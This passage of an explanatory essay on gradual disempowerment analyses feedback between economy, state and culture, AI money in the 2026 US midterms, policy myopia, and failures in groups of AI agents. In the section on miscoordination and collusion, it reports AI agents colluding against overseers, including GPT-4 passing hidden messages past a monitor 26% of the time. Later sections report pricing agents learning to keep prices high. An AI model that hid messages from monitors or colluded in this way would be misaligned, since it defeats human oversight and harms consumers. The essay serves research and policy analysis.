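| **Culture to economy** | Stigma makes it hard for a harmful industry to hire | Custom keeps capable people out of good jobs |

Whoever has power in one system can use it in another, for good or ill. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies investing heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites, so an industry that wants lighter regulation could both lobby politicians and influence what voters see.

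The later history of smoking is more encouraging, because the state and culture eventually restrained the tobacco industry. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, but about 11% did by the early 2020s, after governments taxed cigarettes and restricted advertising and smoking became less acceptable. This took half a century, and millions of smokers died in the meantime.

### Moving the problem instead of solving it

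The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens. This would solve the economic problem, but it would make people depend more on the state while the state depends less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a *shifted burden*. Suppose a family earns $50,000 and pays $10,000 in tax, which leaves it $40,000 to spend. If the family loses its jobs to AI and the government pays it $40,000 a year, it can buy as much as before. But the government no longer collects $10,000 a year from the family's work, and it could now save $40,000 a year by ending the payments.

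People who depend on the state can still have political power. Many pensioners live mainly on government payments, yet politicians are wary of cutting pensions because older people vote in large numbers. But pensions also have the support of workers, who pay for them and expect to receive their own. If nearly everyone lived on payments funded by machines, people would have to rely on elections and courts alone, and the experience of rentier states suggests that strong institutions would need to be in place before that happened.

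Other remedies have similar side effects. A government that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may read and say. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would limit that power but also make the state more vulnerable to whatever had distorted public opinion.

The third claim is that none of the three systems is likely to keep working well enough to correct the other two. AI companies have a reason to resist regulation, and states have a reason to compete in AI. Some people in close relationships with chatbots want those relationships to carry less stigma. People could lose influence in all three systems without these groups coordinating.

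### A model of three systems

A simple model shows how much the links matter. Let E, S and C measure how far the economy, the state and culture have departed from people's interests, with 0 meaning no departure. Each departure shrinks at rate a as people correct it, and each of the other two systems increases it at rate b. For the economy,

dE/dt = −aE + b(S + C)

and the equations for S and C have the same form. If all three departures are equal, each system receives two harmful pushes of b and one correction of a, so the common departure changes at rate 2b − a. With a = 0.10 a year, the results are:

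| Strength of each link (b) | Change per year (2b − a) | What happens to the departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | It halves in about 7 years |
| 0.04 | −0.02 | It halves in about 35 years |
| 0.05 | 0 | It stays the same |
| 0.06 | +0.02 | It doubles in about 35 years |

At b = 0.06, the economy, state and culture together would keep getting worse, even though each would correct itself on its own. An economist who studied only the economy would see a departure that halves every seven years and correctly conclude that the economy was correcting itself. A political scientist and an anthropologist who each studied only their own system would be right to conclude the same about the state and culture.

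The problem can seem to be going away where it began while it grows overall. Suppose b = 0.06 and only the economy has gone wrong, with E = 3 and S and C at 0. After ten years E has fallen to about 1.6, but S and C have each risen to about 1.0, so the total has grown from 3 to about 3.7.

To represent the third claim, suppose AI also adds 1 unit of departure to every system each year. Without links, each departure settles at 10 units. With links of strength b = 0.04 it settles at 50, and with b = 0.06 it never settles. Links too weak to cause runaway decline can therefore still make a steady pressure five times as harmful.

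Nobody has measured a or b, so these numbers show what is possible, not what is likely. In the model, all six links are equally strong and a never changes, although Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people will lose their ability to correct the systems. If b stayed at 0.04 but a fell from 0.10 to 0.07, a departure that had been shrinking by 2% a year would start growing by 1% a year. A linear model also has no thresholds, so it cannot represent a revolution, a sudden collapse or a loss that becomes permanent.

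### The case for expecting resistance

Every link in the model makes things worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment make the same assumption. Jedlička argues that they contain only positive feedback and portray people as onlookers who slide towards catastrophe without seriously resisting.

Major technological changes have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to provoke stronger opposition because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and well placed to organise. The Writers Guild of America, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI.

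Suppose b = 0.06, but as the economy gets worse, angry voters force the government to serve them better. The model can represent this by changing the economy's effect on the state from +0.06 to −0.06. If all three systems start equally far from people's interests, this change cancels out culture's harmful effect on the state, and the state recovers. Soon the economy and culture are harmed only by each other, at a rate of 0.06, which is less than their correction rate of 0.10. Their distance from people's interests eventually halves every 17 years, instead of doubling every 35 years as it would have without the voters' response. The economy still gets slightly worse for almost four years before it improves.

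Resistance can reinforce a trend instead of reversing it. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, so the state served the mill owners more firmly than before. Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would happen the same way everywhere. The European Union's labour protections and welfare systems may help it absorb job losses, China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. However, a country that protects its people at a high economic cost might still fall behind its rivals.

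People may also act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because people believed it and acted on it.

Jedlička's critique is partly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks and balances, protest and revolution, but argue that AI will weaken them. The more important disagreement is about when resistance could succeed. It is most likely to succeed while companies still need workers and governments still need willing soldiers and taxpayers. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict but does not say when people would win, and accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

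### The American midterm elections of 2026

The United States held congressional elections in November 2026, when people still had most of their usual influence. Both sides of this argument would expect AI companies to spend money on politics. They disagree about whether the public would defend itself effectively.

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on lobbying and elections. Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in a single quarter of 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025). The industry's main election fund, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors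 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The fund sought federal rules that would replace stricter state laws. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta also created its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

Some AI money also supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Public First, which backed them, raised $80 million, half from Anthropic. The economy therefore pushed the state in two directions, which a single number such as b cannot represent. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, but a state that relies on one AI company to balance another still depends heavily on AI companies.

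The federal government mostly sided with the industry. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes a presidential order against state AI laws as a challenge to voters' wishes in both Democratic and Republican states. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia criticised the industry's political spending and won his state Senate contest.

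### What worried voters

Gold cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Jobs were one source of unease. Colorado Politics' *AI is already reshaping US politics at every level* (2026) describes growing hostility among younger voters who expect AI to eliminate entry-level work. Graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for bringing up AI in a speech. Parents worried about harmful advice from chatbots. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) compares the campaign to protect children with the fight against tobacco companies in the 1990s.

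Data centres attracted the most organised opposition. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. A campaigner told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. Survey results in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) only partly support this. When researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. Much of the opposition was therefore to local effects such as noise and water use, and might have been similar for a chemical plant.

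Polls differ on how much all this affected votes. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll that let voters name any issue, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important. Both results can be true, since many people may care about an issue that almost nobody puts first. The 0.5% figure is a better guide to what decided the election.

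### What the money bought

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters approved 40 of 41 local measures restricting data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of those measures were in Ohio and that some only changed planning rules. Still, Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts more than 500 places that had already approved bans or pauses before the election.

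By a simple count, the industry did better than its opponents. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. The industry did less well in close contests. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that a Republican senator lost in South Carolina, normally a safe state for the party, despite $4.8 million from two pro-industry committees. Several Republicans supported by Public First also lost.

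The industry's clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a primary election for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent $15 million in support. The side that spent more lost, so the result is weak evidence that money decided the race. The result also produced such a strong backlash among OpenAI employees that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation.

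Donors cannot be sure that the politicians they fund will support the policies they want, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he then endorsed state AI regulation. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised in 2025 to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. He lost to a Democrat who wanted a full moratorium.

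In the model's terms, public anger did change the sign of a link in these cases, which supports Jedlička. It is harder to say how much the anger contributed to the national result. In a survey reported in The Conversation, people who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. But a single survey cannot show whether data centres changed anyone's vote. Some people may have turned against data centres because the party they already preferred did.

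Winning an election also doesn't guarantee a change in the law. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, including laws to test the most powerful models before release. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) notes that most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate and can still face a presidential veto. It gives measures to protect children some of the best chances of passing. The Senate threshold and the veto favour the industry, since blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one.

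The elections therefore support Kulveit and colleagues' account of how companies use economic power, and Jedlička's account of how the public responds. But the elections can't show whether resistance would still work after automation, because the voters in 2026 had jobs, paid taxes and lived next to the sites that companies needed.

### Why governments may react too late

Even a public that wants action may focus on the wrong things. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports the journalist Casey Newton's warning that regulating AI is harder than banning data centres, which companies can build elsewhere. Newton also recalls that Congress passed no meaningful regulation of social media despite years of debate after 2016.

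*Policy myopia* is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers that matter more. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that it could cause disempowerment as well as delay the response to it. The argument has three steps:

- AI systems that compete for attention amplify whatever is most alarming, so governments spend their time and money on emergencies.
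- Experts in long-term problems leave or move to emergency work. Officials hand more decisions to AI and gradually lose the ability to question its advice.
- The values that developers built into the AI stay in place because nobody is able to revise them.

In Sahoo's model of the second step, officials who delegate all their decisions to AI lose 8% of their capacity to question it each year, and those who delegate less lose proportionally less. They lose another 9% a year if they do not use that capacity. Officials who delegate half their decisions and never practise making their own therefore lose 13% a year, which leaves them with about a quarter of their original capacity after ten years. At these rates, Sahoo estimates that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates extend this to 40 or 50 years, and ordinary safeguards delay the irreversible loss but do not prevent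 it.

This conclusion follows from Sahoo's equation, in which capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. If a government hired and trained enough people to add 15% a year, officials' capacity would grow by 2% a year instead of falling by 13%. Sahoo may be right that governments would not pay for this because AI would always look like better value, but many countries already pay for armies they hope never to use.

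The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo calculates that American spending on prevention, such as planning and preparedness, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo also claims that prevention fell from 86% of all federal spending to 52%. The 86% figure can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is around 5% of that. Even if the fall in dollars is accurate, most of it happened before governments used AI much, so it cannot show how AI affects officials' judgement.

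The first step is more convincing, and the midterms partly fit it. Voters could see data centres and restricted them, while few people can see what happens inside an AI laboratory. But the visible problem also drew attention to the less visible one. If Hashim is right that strong safety legislation is now more likely, anger about water and electricity helped to make it so.

Governments may also react late because they have too much to read. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop in which citizens make demands, institutions process them, and the public responds to the decisions. AI makes well-argued letters easier to write but doesn't give officials more time to read them. If an agency received a million comments on a proposed rule and spent five minutes on each, reading them would take about 42 people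 working full-time for a year.

This explanation does not require officials to lose skills or AI to behave badly. A polished letter used to be a rough sign that someone cared enough to write it. Even if the agency used AI to summarise the comments, officials who still read letters that way could mistake many low-effort letters for strong public demand. Or officials could learn to ignore all letters, including those from people with a real grievance.

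How much a delay matters depends on how fast the problem grows. In the model of three systems, a departure that grows by 2% a year is only 22% larger after a ten-year delay. At a continuous rate of 20% a year, it would be more than seven times as large.

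## Groups of AI agents and the outcomes they produce

In 2011 two sellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology textbook, and the asking price climbed to about $24 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%, which takes a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. Someone testing either program alone would have found nothing wrong, because each rule gives a sensible price as long as the rival's price is sensible.

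Today's AI agents can negotiate, persuade and plan, so they can affect each other in many more ways than earlier agents could. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that researchers should study these agents much as they study people and animals, by observing their behavior and changing their circumstances. Researchers cannot tell from a model's internal workings how it will behave among other agents.

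### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. The researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which the researchers took to require pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

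In *conflict*, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none, as in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. If every assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty.

*Collusion* is cooperation that harms someone else, as when two shops agree to keep prices high. AI agents could collude against the people or programs supervising them. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 tried to pass another model messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and 26% of the time it succeeded without an equally capable overseer detecting them.

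Better communication should reduce miscoordination, since agents that want the same thing have no reason to mislead each other. More capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because they are better at acting on the incentives that cause both.

### What changes in a large population

Some dangers grow with the number of agents. For example, errors can build up as information passes between them. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite.

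Harmful instructions can spread quickly among AI agents. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation of up to one million agents in which a single doctored image made an agent misbehave and pass the image on. If each infected agent infects one more per round, the number infected doubles every round and grows from one to over a million in 20 rounds.

Similarity between agents is another danger. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent that makes a serious mistake on 1% of days. If the mistakes are independent, about ten companies are affected on an average day, and the other 990 can help them. If all the agents run on the same model and share its flaw, none fail on 99% of days and all 1,000 fail together on the other 1%. The average number of failures is the same, but an economy can absorb the first pattern far more easily. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models,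 so the second pattern is a realistic concern.

Hammond and colleagues also list selection and feedback loops among their seven risk factors, along with private information, difficulty making trustworthy promises, and weak security. Automated markets are the clearest example of how feedback between programs can harm people.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $600 a day at a competitive one. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,500 for one day. If the rival then charges the competitive price for three days and the first station has to match it, the first station gains $500 once and loses $400 three times, which leaves it $700 worse off than if it had kept its price high.

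The result depends on how much a station values future profit. A station that values each day's profit at half the previous day's counts those three losses as $200, $100 and $50. The total of $350 is less than the $500 gain, so it undercuts.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn such behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation. Two simulated firms could each choose among 15 prices, and a situation consisted of the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations with 15 possible prices each, or 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updates the score for the price it has just charged:

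new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

- α is the weight given to the latest experience.
- δ is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. It was 0.95 in the main experiments.

Suppose that, when prices are high, cutting the price has a score of 100 and keeping it high has a score of 95. The program cuts its price and earns 12, but the rival then cuts its price too, and the best score available in the new situation is 80. This attempt is therefore worth 12 + 0.95 × 80 = 88. With α = 0.15, the score for cutting falls to 98.2. After four such attempts it is about 94, so keeping the price high is now the program's highest-scoring choice.

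The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate. Yet across the range of learning settings, they captured 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If one of them cut its price, the other punished it for a while, then both gradually returned to high prices.

Calvano and colleagues found evidence that the programs were colluding, rather than setting high prices because they had learned badly. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a price cut, and they priced almost competitively. Impatient programs did too, capturing only 16% of the extra profit when δ was 0.35. With three or four firms there was less collusion, though still a substantial amount.

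The programs learned very slowly. At a typical setting they took 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 590 days even if they change prices every minute. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm, and only when competitors are committed to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time needed is an open question, but point out that prices start to rise long before the programs settle.

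German petrol stations provided the first evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and Assad and colleagues compared stations' margins before and after they adopted it. As Hammond and colleagues report, adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with at least two. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that margins in two-station markets rose only when both had adopted the software. If the software had merely helped each station understand its customers better, a lone adopter should have gained too. However, stations do not disclose what software they use, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

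### Collusion between language models

The main objection to the earlier experiments was that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of attempts. This may not apply to language models, which begin with a great deal of written knowledge about business. In simulations by Fish and colleagues, agents based on GPT-4 arrived at high prices within a few hundred periods without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went, so a company could cause collusion without meaning to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also examines whether language models arrive at high prices without being told to collude.

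Firms can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models began with several products and came to specialise in different ones, although they could not communicate. It also cites work on collusion between shopping platforms and sellers, in which each side learned a strategy that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. The two strategies reinforced each other at the buyers' expense.

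More recent papers suggest that collusion may be harder to sustain outside such simple experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which differences in patience undermine collusion because the less patient agent has more to gain from a price cut, as in the petrol station example, where one impatient station is enough to bring the high price down. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that most experiments involve only two sellers, whereas collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, both in theory and in laboratory studies with people.

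The danger therefore seems greatest in markets with two or three sellers who use similar software. There are many such markets, including those for petrol in rural areas and for specialist parts. Competition law is poorly prepared for them because it mostly targets explicit agreements, and these sellers may not have made one.

### How one sale became a crash

Collusion develops over weeks or months, but automated trading can go wrong before anyone has time to read a warning. The standard example is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission examined in a joint report that year.

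That afternoon, when markets were already nervous about Greek debt, an investment fund started selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts rose and fell with the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This was meant to make it sell slowly in a quiet market, but it failed once other programs joined in:

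1. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought many of the fund's contracts.
2. They soon wanted to get rid of them, and sold them largely to each other.
3. This raised the trading volume, although few new buyers had arrived.
4. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

Volume in this loop grows without limit if the fund's contracts change hands often enough. Let B be the ordinary volume per minute, and let k be the number of times each of the fund's contracts changes hands within a minute. Total volume V then settles where V = B + 0.09kV, which gives V = B/(1 − 0.09k). If k = 5, volume is 1.8 times its ordinary level. If k = 10, it is ten times the ordinary level, and if k exceeds about 11, it keeps growing.

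According to the regulators, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The contract's price fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes. Many firms' programs stopped trading shares, which left some shares with almost no buyers. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. Hammond and colleagues put the market's loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

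The futures market stopped falling after the exchange's safeguard halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price then began to recover.

The cause is still debated. Later studies concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader with placing fake orders that added to the pressure on prices. The episode still shows that programs following reasonable rules can create a feedback loop that none of their owners wants. Hammond and colleagues suggest compulsory pauses for other groups of AI agents. A pause is harder to arrange when agents deal with each other across thousands of websites, because no single exchange can stop them all.

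### Experiments on populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models would develop shared conventions. They repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Both agents in a pair chose a name from the same list, earning points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their own recent meetings and did not know they belonged to a larger group, but each group came to agree on a single name.

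The groups also favoured some names over others, even when an agent choosing alone showed no preference. A small bias in how agents react to each other can cause this. Suppose half of a large group starts with name A and half with name B, so a test of their first choices would find no bias. Whenever two agents disagree, both end up with A 55% of the time and with B 45% of the time. The share using A, x, then grows by 0.1x(1 − x) each round. This is the replicator equation again, with an advantage of 10% per round, and A reaches 99% after about 45 rounds.

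A small group of agents that always used a different name could eventually convert everyone else. The number needed depended on the model and the name. To see why there is a threshold, suppose each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and copies whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the population always uses a new name, few ordinary agents meet three partners out of five who use it, and the name's share settles at about 20%. If 20% always use it, each convert makes further conversions more likely until everyone has switched. The threshold under this rule is about 17%. In a similar experiment with people, Centola and colleagues (2018) found a threshold of about 25%.

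If real agents behave like this, someone who controlled a modest share of them could change how they all behave. But Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that Ashery and colleagues' agents were otherwise alike. They also had no reason to care which name won, whereas an agent that loses money under a new convention may resist it.

Sharing a resource is a harder test, because each agent gains by taking more. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-tonne limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake is full again a month later. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 the next month and 40 the month after, which is less than the 60 tonnes they want to catch. Other versions involve grazing and pollution.

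Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, and the best of them sustained the shared resource in only 54% of cases. Weaker models did better when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. In a 2025 replication, Curvo and colleagues found that large models could cooperate with or without this prompt, while smaller ones still needed it. The original failures therefore came at least partly from weak reasoning. Better reasoning is less likely to help when an agent is instructed to earn as much as possible for its owner.

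Models also differ in ways that appear only over time. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to each other and later generations inherited the strategies of the most successful. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating at a rate of about 80–90%. GPT-4 groups began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. A company that chooses a model for its own convenience may therefore affect how cooperative a whole market becomes.

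### Public platforms and the requirements for a society

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seemed to show how such groups behave outside the laboratory. Its agents appeared to found religions and complain about humans, and their posts attracted worldwide attention. The network soon looked less remarkable, after the security company Wiz found that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, who had roughly 88 agents each on average.

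*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents on Moltbook normally ran at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting them. It found that none of the famous episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to each other. A million agents posting in the same place may therefore influence one another less than two dozen agents playing a naming game for points.

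Lee and colleagues set out four properties that a group of AI agents needs before it counts as a society:

- **Individual objectives.** Each agent pursues its own aims or its user's, even against the interests of the group. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that work together on one piece of software do not qualify.
- **Rules and governance.** The agents share rules about what they may do and what happens if they break them. Agents that happen to meet on the open internet lack these.
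- **Autonomy.** The agents mostly make their own decisions instead of carrying out fixed instructions.
- **Scale and complexity.** Many agents interact over a long period, and patterns arise that nobody could explain by looking at the agents one at a time.

In their view, no existing system has all four. Moltbook has the scale, but outsiders cannot tell how much its agents act on their own or whether they have stable aims. Market simulations have agents with competing aims, but usually only a few of them.

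The definition is useful for deciding what to study, but systems that fall outside it can also be dangerous. Lee and colleagues do not count trading programs as a society because the programs follow fixed strategies, yet programs of this kind helped wipe out $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

### How separate agent markets should be

If groups of agents can crash a market, one response is to keep their markets apart from the rest of the economy. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call a set of markets in which AI agents trade with each other a *sandbox economy*. They classify such economies by whether people designed them and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the world outside and the reverse. These examples illustrate the combinations:

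| | Mostly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A test market that uses play money | A licensed exchange where agents trade for real clients |
| **Accidental** | Agents that trade only computing time, because ordinary banks will not serve them | Agents that buy and sell in ordinary markets |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an accidental, permeable agent economy unless someone acts to prevent it. No single actor controls how permeable it is, so a barrier would need collective action, as safety does when competitors are racing.

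Agents in a completely sealed market couldn't book real hotels or buy real goods, which people want them to do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If agents could convert at most $10 million an hour, a ten-minute crash could move no more than about $1.7 million into or out of the ordinary economy, however many trades they made. The limit would also delay useful trade, and agents would have an incentive to get around it.

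Separation would do little about inequality between users. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One lets the other have it in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user values more. Both users gain, but early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. Over thousands of negotiations a day, a small advantage in each could add up to a large transfer from people with cheap assistants to people with expensive ones.

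### Whether a group can have goals of its own

Hammond and colleagues treat a group of AI agents as having a goal if assuming that it has one helps to predict what it does. By the same standard, a termite colony has the goal of building a mound, even though a single termite cannot build one and it would be odd to say that it wants one. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views in one direction, although each is designed only to increase engagement or remove unwanted posts.

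The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown that a group's judgements can differ from its members' even when it decides everything by majority vote. In a standard version of their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which the law requires only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Damages owed? |
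|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. To be consistent, the court has to overrule the majority on at least one question. For example, it could vote only on the contract and the breach and then apply the law, but it would then award damages that two of the three judges oppose. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these. They conclude that a group which corrects such contradictions over time can be an agent in its own right, with views that do not simply follow from its members' views on each question.

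The same arithmetic would apply to three AI agents voting on a company's purchases. A group can reach a conclusion most of its members reject, but that doesn't show that the group wants anything or would keep pursuing it if someone tried to stop it.

*Hierarchical Agency* argues that there is still no good mathematical account of how agents combine into larger agents. It calls for a *scale-free* theory, in which the same description fits a part of a mind, a person, a company and a country.

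The usual way to combine several agents into one is to give the combined agent a weighted average of their goals. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and each extra slice is worth as much to them as the last. If Alice's goal has a weight of 0.51 and Bob's 0.49, the combined agent gives Alice every slice, so Bob has no reason to join. If the weights are equal, it has no preference about who gets the slices, so neither can count on getting any.

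The *coalitional agency* proposal is that members of a group should agree on a procedure none of them can exploit, rather than on a fixed set of combined goals. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses, each can secure half without trusting the other. Proponents hope that voting, auctions and prediction markets could work similarly inside larger agents, with vote results serving as the group's goals and market prices as its beliefs.

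Critics reply that weighted averages work well enough in less extreme cases. If Alice and Bob each valued a second slice less than the first, the combined agent would divide the cake. Others doubt that one theory can fit every scale. The cells of an animal survive or die together, so evolution has made them cooperate far more closely than the members of a company, who can leave and join a competitor.

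These ideas remain conjecture, as their supporters acknowledge. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of group goals speculative and knew of no case among advanced AI agents. Researchers could look for one by blocking whatever a group of agents seems to be pursuing. If the group has a goal of its own, it should find another route to the same result, much as termites repair a damaged mound, even after people have replaced some of its members. Recovery alone would not prove that the group had a goal, because competition between the agents could make a robust agent-agnostic process recover in the same way even if the group had none.

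## Agreements and rules that change the outcome

The two petrol stations kept their prices high because each expected the other to punish a price cut. AI companies and governments could use the same kind of threat to hold each other to safety rules. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when such a threat would work.

Suppose two players meet every month, with the same payoffs as before (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 for cheating a cooperator). Each cooperates until it discovers that the other has cheated, then cheats in every later round. Discovery takes k rounds. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one.

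A cooperator gets 3 in every round. A cheater gets 5 for k rounds and 1 from then on. The first k rounds carry a fraction 1 − δ^k of the total weight and the later rounds carry δ^k, so the cheater's weighted average is 5(1 − δ^k) + δ^k, or 5 − 4δ^k. Cooperation is at least as good if this is no more than 3, which means

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
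|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Slow *verification*, the checking of whether others are keeping an agreement, can therefore destroy an agreement that fast verification would sustain.

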